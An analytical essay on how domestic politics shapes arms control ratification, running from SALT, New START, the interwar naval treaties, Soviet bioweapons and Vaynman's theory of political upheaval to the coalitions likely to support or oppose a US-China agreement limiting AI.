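Kreps and colleagues use a model to explain why Democratic presidents have had to give more than Republicans. Its central actors are a president, a pivotal legislator and an endorser, a legislator with enough expertise to know whether a treaty is safe. Each wants the country to do well against its rival but would also like to spend money on other things. If the country spends a share m of its resources on its armed forces and the rival spends a share n, each actor receives

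(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n).

The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing over, multiplied by g, the importance the actor gives to that competition. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

Suppose both countries spend 0.2, and a treaty would cut this to 0.1. If both comply, each side's share of the prize stays at one half and everyone gains 0.1. If the rival cheats and still spends 0.2, the complying country's share falls to one third. A hawk with a g of 1.5 then loses 0.25 from the smaller share and, after saving 0.1, is 0.15 worse off. A dove with a g of 0.5 loses about 0.08, less than the 0.1 saved, and so would sign even if the rival were certain to cheat.

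Most senators do not know how trustworthy the rival is. If a hawkish president signs a treaty, they can infer that it is probably safe. They learn little from a dove's signature, because a dove might have signed even if the rival were untrustworthy. This is the reasoning behind the saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China.

A dove can solve the problem by winning the endorsement of a hawk whose judgement other senators trust. In the model, the endorsement can convince them even if it was bought with a side payment, because they learn from the size of the payment. Suppose the hawk above belongs to the opposition party and values denying the president a victory at 0.15. If the treaty is safe, the hawk gains 0.1 from it and needs a payment of just over 0.05 to endorse it. If the rival will cheat, the hawk loses 0.15 from the treaty and needs just over 0.30. Senators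 who see the hawk endorse the treaty for the lower payment can conclude that it is safe.

The ratification premium is Kreps and colleagues' term for the extra concessions that a dovish president has to make to get a treaty ratified. Polarisation raises it, because senators become more eager to see the other party's president fail. The model cannot separate this motive from real worry about national security, since a partisan senator and a very hawkish one would demand the same concessions.

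### What Carter and Obama paid

To test the idea, Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of similar nuclear agreements. In each pair, a Republican had signed one agreement and a Democrat had signed the other. Nixon won approval for SALT I after agreeing to spend more on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway, so Nixon conceded little.

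Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs supported SALT II when he signed it in June 1979, but he still needed the backing of a respected hawk in the Senate. The most useful candidate was Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia, who wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent, but in December he announced an increase of around 4 per cent, although some liberal senators complained that a larger military budget violated the spirit of the treaty.

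The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on ratification. Kreps and colleagues think he had nearly succeeded. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed strategic warheads but relied on inspections under an earlier treaty, and that treaty expired in 2009. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called the Moscow Treaty flimsy, but nobody in the Senate voted against it. Obama's New START had similar limits and its own inspections, yet it faced far more opposition. One Republican senator argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator.

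Obama offered $80 billion for modernising the nuclear arsenal when he sent New START to the Senate. After Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterm elections, he added another $4.1 billion. He also promised in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. His officials had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl, whose lead on the treaty other Republicans followed, but Kyl withdrew his support in November. The administration kept the offer open and gained the endorsement of Bob Corker of Tennessee, and the Senate approved the treaty in December. In a Pew survey that month, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

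Both comparisons fit the theory but do not prove it. Carter dealt with a more threatening Soviet Union than Nixon had, and New START's new inspection system gave senators more to object to. The case studies also leave out the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the one agreement that a dove put to a vote and lost. The evidence is strong that Carter and Obama made concessions to win hawks' support, but weaker on how often such concessions are enough.

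### What approval of an AI agreement might cost

A president known for wanting to win the AI race might get limits approved more easily than one who had long campaigned for a pause. Senators could reason that such a president would accept limits only if they were safe. That inference fails if the president has another reason to sign, such as prestige or a trade deal. The easy passage of the Moscow Treaty also suggests that senators who trust a hawk may not look closely at weak verification.

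The usual concession to hawks could also do more harm in an AI agreement than in arms control. Presidents seeking support for arms control treaties have mostly offered hawks military spending in areas the treaty did not restrict. If an AI agreement capped training by companies, a hawkish senator might ask for a larger military AI programme in return. That programme could use the same kinds of chips to build similar systems, leaving the country little safer.

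A foreign government might then refuse to comply. Kreps and colleagues accept that a rival could abandon a treaty if the side payments made its own cuts unsafe. They found no sign that Moscow objected to the military spending Carter and Obama offered. But Moscow could count missiles and warheads, whereas a rival would find it much harder to tell whether a new military data centre was a harmless concession or a way around the cap. Roads or hospitals would be safer payments, although Kreps and colleagues think an endorser who accepted benefits unrelated to defence would lose credibility on national security.

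Leaders might also have to make concessions to more people. Few interest groups have taken part in arms control debates, but many lobby and inform Congress on trade agreements. AI is like trade in this respect, because large companies have money at stake and employ their own experts. A single trusted senator would be less able to settle the matter for everyone else.

### Leicht's case against waiting for incentives to align

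Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that governments may never have the incentives to make a preventive AI agreement before the most powerful systems arrive. The United States needs little from other countries, since it builds most of the leading models and controls much of the chip supply. If its politicians wanted to regulate AI, they could usually do so at home. Verification would require the United States and China to expose some of their most closely guarded secrets. Other governments have too little expertise and leverage to push the two into a deal.

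The problem is worse because governments disagree about how important AI is and keep changing their minds. A treaty negotiated by consumer-protection officials may mean little to the generals or finance ministers who take over once AI seems more important. Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a seemingly minor subject. When AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened earlier compromises and the law almost failed.

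Leicht instead expects useful agreements to be reactions to events. A cyberattack, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue groups or an unbearably expensive arms race could suddenly give governments a shared reason to act. Leaders would then negotiate narrow deals at crisis summits, with little time to create new institutions. He wants experts to prepare simple proposals in advance, each of which politicians could adopt on its own.

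In Putnam's terms, a crisis would widen the win-sets by making it worse to have no agreement. The pivotal ratifier who accepts a strictness of 3 today might accept 5 after a disaster, without any side payment. But the crisis would have to make ratifiers more afraid of AI than of the rival. The invasion of Afghanistan narrowed the win-set for SALT II because it convinced senators that they could not trust the Soviet Union. An AI-assisted attack that Americans blamed on China might do the same to an AI agreement.

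In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) also doubts that crises reliably lead to agreements. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis showed leaders how dangerous nuclear competition was, but is unsure whether later false alarms made governments more willing to negotiate. He also finds it hard to imagine a new arms control agreement without opposition from a sizeable group in Congress.

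Leicht's claim that the United States needs little from others is less convincing about the race itself. Congress can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so an American government that feared both an AI catastrophe and a Chinese victory would need China's cooperation, as the models of a trust dilemma suggest. Leicht was also writing before the two countries opened their AI dialogue. But the dialogue has produced no agreed limits, and it grew out of the sort of direct deal-making that he thought the Trump administration would still accept.

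The best reply to Leicht is that even if political will comes only after a crisis, governments need to build much of the verification system beforehand. The evidence comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which reviewed how countries had checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement. It found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each, but those systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to both.

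Baker recommends the same approach for AI. Engineers would first develop ways to check chips without revealing what companies were using them for. Governments would then set up a limited inspection system, with legal powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will. He calculates that, with this preparation, the direct cost of inspecting data centres could be similar to or lower than what countries already accept for nuclear inspections. He concedes that governments currently give AI security too low a priority to accept much expense.

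Leicht's own favourite example supports this reply. He treats the 2015 Iran deal as a reactive agreement, because governments already knew how dangerous nuclear weapons and Iran's programme were. But the deal relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had decades of experience under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators at an AI crisis summit would have no comparable agency to inspect data centres, even if they had a proposal ready.

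Preparation would also need domestic approval, since somebody has to fund the research and let the first inspectors in. Ratifiers would have to concede much less for those steps than for a cap on training. A senator who would reject any agreement stricter than 3 might still vote for a trial inspection of a few data centres, particularly if one of them was in the senator's own state and came with federal money.

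## What the history of arms control shows about leaders and their coalitions

If domestic politics decides whether countries limit their weapons, it should explain outcomes that the national interest cannot. Better evidence comes from cases where the leaders changed but the country's situation stayed much the same, or where one part of a government undermined an agreement another part had signed, than from generals' opposition to a treaty, which may also have been bad for the country. Interwar Japan and the late Soviet Union provide examples of both kinds of case. In each country, domestic opponents often did more to weaken agreements after leaders signed them than to stop leaders from signing.

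### How Japan's navy split over the naval treaties

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Japan agreed to limit its battleships and battlecruisers to 60 per cent of the American tonnage. A model that treats each state as a single player explains this easily. The navy was taking nearly a third of Japan's national budget, and the United States had far more industry, so Japan would have fallen further behind in an open race. The Americans also promised not to strengthen their bases in the Philippines and Guam. It is harder to explain by national strength alone why the United States signed. It could have won the race, but Congress was unlikely to pay for the ships.

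Japanese naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be 50 per cent stronger than the defender. By that reasoning, Japan would be safe with 70 per cent of the American tonnage, because the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong. With 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted 60 per cent because he thought Japan could not afford a war with the United States. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser and no relation, strongly objected. Officers who agreed with the minister became known as the treaty faction, and their opponents as the fleet faction.

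The factions fought again over the London treaty of 1930, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan tonnage equal to nearly 70 per cent of the American total, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to save money and had just won an election. Katō Kanji, by then head of the Naval General Staff, claimed that the government had no right to set the fleet's size against the staff's advice, because the constitution placed the armed forces under the emperor's command. Hamaguchi pushed the treaty through, and the navy got money for ships and aircraft that the treaty still permitted. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the next year.

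By 1934 the fleet faction had forced leading treaty supporters into retirement. Japan gave notice that December that it would leave the Washington treaty.

Japan was still much poorer than the United States, so the economic argument for limits still applied. Its conquest of Manchuria in 1931 had made war with the United States more likely and a large navy more valuable, so national interest could explain the withdrawal. But the fleet faction had opposed the limits for a decade before the conquest, and by 1934 it had gained control of the navy. This is good evidence that a change of coalition can end an agreement, but weaker evidence that the admirals acted for private gain. A bigger fleet meant more money and commands for them, but they also had a military argument for it.

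### Why the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

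Models that treat each state as a single player predict cheating when detection is this unlikely. Some Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had really ended its own programme in 1969. If they were right, giving up the weapons would have left the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

National interest explains the size of the programme less well. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the germ weapons endangered its own citizens. But several groups inside the government benefited. The armed forces got new weapons. Scientists led by the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov could get money for modern molecular biology by promising military uses. Secrecy kept out most officials who might have asked whether the programme was worth its cost.

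The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, even though he wanted agreements with the West and its discovery could have ruined them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, then sent Gorbachev a memo about the programme's history. A copy of the memo is in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an arms control official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff.

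The memo does not show that Gorbachev was unaware of the programme until then. He may have known and decided that a confession would destroy the trust he was building. The military and its scientists may equally have kept the programme going without much direction from him. Both explanations depend on interests inside the government, but those interests worked against Gorbachev only in the second.

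The revelation did not stop arms control either, and Washington signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with Moscow in 1991. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the two countries had already negotiated the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements with a radar station at Krasnoyarsk and a new missile. Moscow addressed those violations only in 1989.

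### Gorbachev and the Soviet armed forces

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This unequal exchange could still have served the Soviet national interest, because the economy was struggling and the American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But the economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and Gorbachev's predecessors had rejected Ronald Reagan's 1981 proposal to eliminate such missiles. Moscow's position changed partly because the Americans began deploying their missiles only in 1983, so by 1987 it had more to gain from removing them.

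The Soviet decision-making system also favoured the military. A group known as the Big Five prepared negotiating positions. Its members came from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the KGB, the commission in charge of military industry and the Central Committee staff. Gorbachev sometimes bypassed the group. In April 1987 he offered to include the Oka missile in the treaty, although his generals said its range was too short for the treaty to cover. A month later a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister and dismiss other officers.

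The Soviet military cooperated on some arms control. The General Staff drafted Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, although some officers may have supported it because they thought it would never happen. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, helped negotiate the INF Treaty.

Soviet leaders had long kept military sites secret for domestic as well as military reasons. According to Egel and Vaynman, they feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the authority of the Soviet system. In the mid-1980s the leadership decided it needed less secrecy, which helped make intrusive inspections acceptable. A model that treats state security as fixed would not account for this change, because the leaders were partly protecting the regime.

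Resistance continued after Gorbachev signed. Before the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe took effect, Soviet commanders moved large numbers of tanks and guns east of the Urals, outside the area it covered. They also reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that this exempted the divisions from the limits. The dispute held up American ratification until Moscow compromised in June 1991. Two months later, the defence minister and the party official in charge of military industry joined a coup against Gorbachev. Their main aim was to stop him giving more power to the Soviet republics, so arms control was at most one of their grievances.

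Gorbachev's record is strong evidence that it matters who leads a country. But it fits poorly with the idea that rulers sign agreements to protect themselves, since his concessions increased the number of powerful people who wanted him gone. He seems to have judged the national interest differently from his predecessors.

### Which leaders are best placed to make peace

Gorbachev also fits poorly with the view that hawks find it easier to make peace, since he plainly wanted cooperation and still achieved it. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An autocrat does not have to win over poorly informed voters. Some autocrats answer to senior officials, but those officials usually know foreign affairs well and don't need a hawk to assure them that a deal is safe. A dove in an autocracy can therefore pursue cooperation.

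Goldfien also argues that foreign governments would rather deal with a hawk in a democracy, because a hawk can win support at home. They prefer a dove in an autocracy, where leaders have less need to persuade the public, because a dove is more eager to negotiate.

Goldfien tests the theory on the end of the Cold War and on the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin were elected hawks, while Gorbachev and Egypt's Anwar Sadat were doves who faced little electoral pressure. Goldfien finds that in both cases the hawks' reputations helped them win support at home for a deal, and that the doves were attractive partners because they could make bold offers.

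The pattern the two cases share is striking because they differ in so many other ways. But because both pairs of leaders had the same combination of types and both made peace, we cannot tell from them how often an autocratic dove fails or an autocratic hawk succeeds. Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1972 looks like a counterexample, because Mao Zedong was hardly a dove.

Neither dovish leader was safe, even though neither had to answer to voters. Islamist militants led by an army officer killed Sadat in 1981, and the peace with Israel was one of their grievances. Egypt kept the treaty, so an agreement can survive the violent removal of the leader who made it.

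### How political upheaval can make an agreement possible

In Goldfien's account, foreign governments know roughly what sort of leader they face. Jane Vaynman, who developed the theory of the monitoring trade-off with Andrew Coe, thinks uncertainty can help. In *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026), she argues that domestic political volatility in one country can make its adversary more willing to sign an arms control agreement. She uses the term for political change that could alter foreign policy, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest.

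The argument depends on what the adversary believed before the upheaval. Vaynman supposes that a state has either a high or a low incentive to cheat. An adversary that is 90 per cent sure which kind of state it faces has little uncertainty, and one that sees an even chance has the most. Upheaval makes a confident adversary less certain, because it now has reason to doubt its old assessment but doesn't know what will replace it.

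Some invented numbers show how this could lead to different kinds of agreement. Suppose open competition is worth 0 to a state. An informal understanding is worth 10 if the rival complies and −20 if it cheats. A written agreement with light monitoring, under which each side reports on its own activities, is worth 8 or −10 in the same two cases. Inspections are more burdensome but catch cheating sooner, so an agreement with inspections is worth 4 or −2. The table gives the average payoff from each.

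| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −8.0 | −2.8 | 0.4 | Inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −8.2 | −1.4 | Open competition |

A state that sees only a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour will cheat does not need a formal agreement. If the neighbour's government falls and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the state will want a written agreement with light monitoring. Vaynman calls this hedging. A state that sees a 90 per cent chance that its rival will cheat will refuse any deal. If a new leader takes power in the rival state and the chance falls to 60 per cent, an agreement with inspections becomes worthwhile. Vaynman calls this risking.

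In the second case, the state still thinks its rival would probably cheat. It doesn't need to trust the new leader or know that he or she is a reformer. But the opportunity is fragile. If inspections exposed military secrets worth another 1 point, the inspections would be worth −0.6 at a 60 per cent chance of cheating, and the two states would go on competing.

A similar argument applies before a leader leaves office. The political scientist Schub, whose work PRI (2021) describes, expects a state to be more willing to make peace when it hears that its enemy's leader may soon lose power. At best, the successor will be easier to live with, making peace less burdensome in the long run, and at worst the successor will be no better and the state will fight the war it already expected.

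Neither argument requires a ruler to gain privately from an agreement. Even if every leader pursued the national interest as they saw it, upheaval would still matter because it might change the leader or the leader's priorities. Evidence for Vaynman's theory therefore supports the view that domestic politics affects agreements, but not that rulers put themselves before their countries.

### Two centuries of agreements

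Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her definition covers any written agreement between actual or potential adversaries that restrains their military forces or activities. It includes demilitarised zones, bans on whole classes of weapon, and terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies.

Vaynman's doctoral dissertation (2014) tested the theory on agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As the theory predicts, the effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations. The book's statistical analysis compares pairs of states, including pairs that signed no agreement. It counts cabinet changes as well as new leaders, and measures unrest by demonstrations, riots and strikes.

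Including pairs of states that signed nothing has a major advantage over studying only famous treaties, because it shows whether upheaval was also common when states failed to agree. But the comparison can still mislead when upheaval and agreement share a cause. Germany had a revolution in 1918 and accepted the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, both because it had lost the war. Unless the analysis fully accounted for the defeat, this case would make upheaval seem to help states agree even if uncertainty played no part. Comparing pairs can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. The Washington naval treaty had five signatories, which makes ten pairs, but all ten come from a single negotiation.

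A large effect on a rare event may also make little practical difference. If two rivals had a 1 per cent chance of signing an agreement in a quiet year and upheaval doubled it, the chance would still be only 2 per cent.

The results concern the signing of agreements, and the same upheaval may also make agreements end sooner. Japan left the naval treaties after one faction defeated another, and Donald Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal after replacing the president who made it. The statistical evidence on regime type is less direct because Baliga and colleagues studied military disputes, not agreements. Uppsala University's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* contains separate records of arms control agreements, which other researchers could use to check whether Vaynman's pattern holds under a different definition.

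### Four agreements that followed upheaval

Vaynman begins her book with a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, when Reagan's advisers asked him how much verification the INF Treaty should include. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. If the Americans had recognised Gorbachev as a dove, as Goldfien's account suggests, they would have had less reason to insist on inspections. The disagreement therefore supports Vaynman's account over Goldfien's, although mobile missiles are so hard to monitor from outside that the Americans might have wanted inspectors whoever was in charge.

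The evidence from the Soviet side is thinner. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. A memo in the Kataev papers describes Reagan as in a "serious position" at home. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders wondered whether this pressure had made the United States more serious about arms control, but she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. The memo shows that Moscow was watching American politics, but not that this changed its negotiating position.

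Gorbachev was also the third new Soviet leader in less than three years. Yuri Andropov replaced Leonid Brezhnev in 1982, and Konstantin Chernenko replaced Andropov in 1984. Neither change produced an agreement, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in 1983. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's arrival as different from the earlier successions, partly because Gorbachev also shook up the rest of the leadership. That is reasonable, but the theory needs a criterion, set in advance, for which changes are big enough to count. Otherwise, someone applying it could cite the successions that led to treaties and explain away the rest.

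The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel followed food riots in Egypt and an Israeli election, both in 1977. In Vaynman's theory, such events matter because they make the other side less sure what to expect. But the riots could also have given President Sadat his own reason to seek peace, since a government short of money for food has less to spend on its army. He made the boldest move himself, flying to Jerusalem that November. If unrest leads to agreements mainly by changing what the troubled government wants, it supports a theory about leaders' need to stay in power more than one about their rivals' uncertainty.

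India and Pakistan's Lahore Declaration of February 1999 is Vaynman's example of hedging. Both countries had recently changed governments and tested nuclear weapons. They promised to notify each other of missile tests, a commitment that required little monitoring. While Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was making peace, his army was preparing to seize positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. How much Sharif knew about the plan is still disputed. Fighting broke out at Kargil within months, and in October the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew Sharif.

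Iran shows that political upheaval can help or hinder an agreement. In 2009, after protests over a disputed presidential election, Iran considered a deal to send much of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad initially favoured it, but his domestic rivals attacked it and the deal collapsed. A new president, Hassan Rouhani, took office in 2013, and two years later Iran accepted extensive inspections. Political turmoil may make other countries more willing to risk a deal with a government while leaving that government too weak to carry it out.

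In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for the New START nuclear treaty, draws on the theory to urge policymakers in Russia, China and the United States to look for openings at times of rapid change and mistrust. The advice is sensible if negotiators can prepare quietly and wait. Creating instability in a rival country to get a treaty would be dangerous, because a government that suspected this would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

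### Why treaty records can hide rulers' interests

Like a count of Senate votes, a history of negotiations leaves out the agreements that leaders never attempted. In a hypothetical set of 100 occasions when a treaty would have helped two countries, rulers with private reasons to refuse might prevent talks on 60, and negotiators might succeed on 30 of the other 40. A historian who studied only the negotiations would see a success rate of 75 per cent and might conclude that rulers' interests seldom matter, although those interests prevented twice as many agreements as the countries signed.

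The main studies also provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, because Goldfien and Vaynman both rely on the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Two theories can fit the same events without supporting each other.

Officials' motives are hard to establish. An admiral who wants more ships will write about defending the country, whether or not he is also thinking of his career. Participants in successful negotiations often describe their aims years later, when they know how events turned out. Budgets, promotions and dismissals are more reliable evidence because they show who gained and who lost, but they cannot show that an official would have acted differently without the reward.

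Relations between the United States and China are a difficult case for Vaynman's theory. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, notes that several American administrations have tried to begin arms control negotiations with China. The White House changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, which should have made Beijing less certain about American intentions, but the two countries have still not agreed to binding limits on their nuclear forces. Xi Jinping has led China throughout, so Washington has had less reason to revise its beliefs about China.

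Their understanding on military AI fits neither of Vaynman's paths, since two governments that distrust each other should want strong verification before they take a risk. Without a written text, it would not count as a formal agreement in her data. It may be a cautious first step, or it may have required so little of both leaders that neither needed to know whether the other would comply.

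## Who gains and who loses from an AI agreement in the United States

An AI agreement would hurt some Americans far more than others. A cap on training could reduce Nvidia's sales almost at once, whereas most voters would notice it only through products that were delayed or never released. No government has published a draft agreement, so the best evidence of how Americans would react is what they have said and done about domestic AI rules. This evidence is imperfect because a company that opposes rules binding only American firms might accept the same rules if they also bound Chinese firms.

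### The president and his advisers

Donald Trump could present an agreement with China as a diplomatic success on an issue where he polls badly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But he cannot run for a third term, so his party would get most of the electoral benefit.

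The drawbacks would come sooner. If AI companies cut their investment, growth and share prices could fall while the president was still in office. He might also anger donors, although it is not always clear what they want. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Musk has also said that AI companies should slow down, so it is unclear whether he would push the president for or against an agreement.

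Trump has mostly opposed limits. He cancelled Joe Biden's safety reporting requirements soon after returning to office in 2025, and six months later the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice-President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks.

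Not all of Trump's officials defend the industry. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

Some advisers have had money at stake. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, ethics waivers that let him work on policy while keeping some technology holdings. The waivers show that he had a possible conflict of interest, but they don't show that it changed his advice. He had spent his career investing in technology start-ups, and might well have opposed regulation even if he had sold every share.

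### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Some of the winners want to use their new power against the industry. In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. After the election, Casar called protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority for the new House majority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

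From January, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents, but they cannot make Trump negotiate with China. They also cannot easily pass a law without his support, since he can veto it and Republicans can block most bills in the Senate. A law that limited only American companies could help or hurt negotiations. It would give inspectors legal powers they would need under an agreement, but China would have less reason to accept limits of its own if the United States had already slowed down.

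Members of Congress who support limits might win votes but also attract hostile advertising. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

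The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state law on AI safety. NDTV Profit reports that when Bores ran in a Democratic primary for the House, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost. Other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI law is politically dangerous, though more outside AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

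The networks' win-loss records are a poor guide to their influence. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. It also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

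Politicians did not always side with the groups that spent money to elect them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. It also spent heavily on Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah, who has called for federal guardrails. Still, blocking an agreement takes far fewer allies than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

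### The armed services

American commanders would gain from an agreement that kept dangerous systems out of Chinese hands or reduced the chance of an accident starting a war. They would lose weapons they expected to be better than China's, and they might have to let foreign inspectors near computers that hold military secrets.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed services to build AI into a range of military systems. He has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its operators intend. Officers may disagree with Hegseth, who is a political appointee, because they would have to answer for a weapon that attacked the wrong target. But they rarely contradict a defence secretary in public.

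The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November may require little change from the armed services, because a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already required designers to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Military support for a cap on AI training would be much harder to win, and senators would probably ask the Joint Chiefs about it before voting.

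### Chip firms, cloud firms and their investors

The firms that supply computing power have the clearest financial reason to oppose a cap. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion worldwide on buildings and equipment in 2026. Their plans had grown by the spring, when Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone intended to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

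A cap would not make these data centres worthless, because customers would keep using existing models and companies could still train smaller ones. A cloud company might lose only part of its expected growth. Nvidia is more exposed because it sells chips to nearly every developer in the race, and its sales depend on those customers continuing to build. Verification would also put confidential information at risk, since inspectors could learn how a firm designs its systems or who its customers are. Chatham House notes that companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure when secrecy and speed bring such large rewards.

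Investors' interests depend on what they own. An investor with a large stake in a leading developer might welcome rules that slowed its competitors, while one who funds start-ups needs new companies to have a chance of overtaking old ones. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in many start-ups, gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. Their donations fit their interest in start-ups, but they also fit the two men's long-standing public belief that regulation holds back useful technology. Another prominent investor, Ron Conway, gave to Leading the Future and then distanced himself from it in October.

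### Why AI developers disagree about slowing down

Several AI companies endorsed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of a slowdown. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company promised to slow down alone, since it could have lost customers by doing so.

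A binding rule would remove that danger. It could also raise the leading companies' profits, because each now has to pay for expensive training runs to keep up with the others. Altman has projected that a single training run for a future frontier model could require $100 billion.

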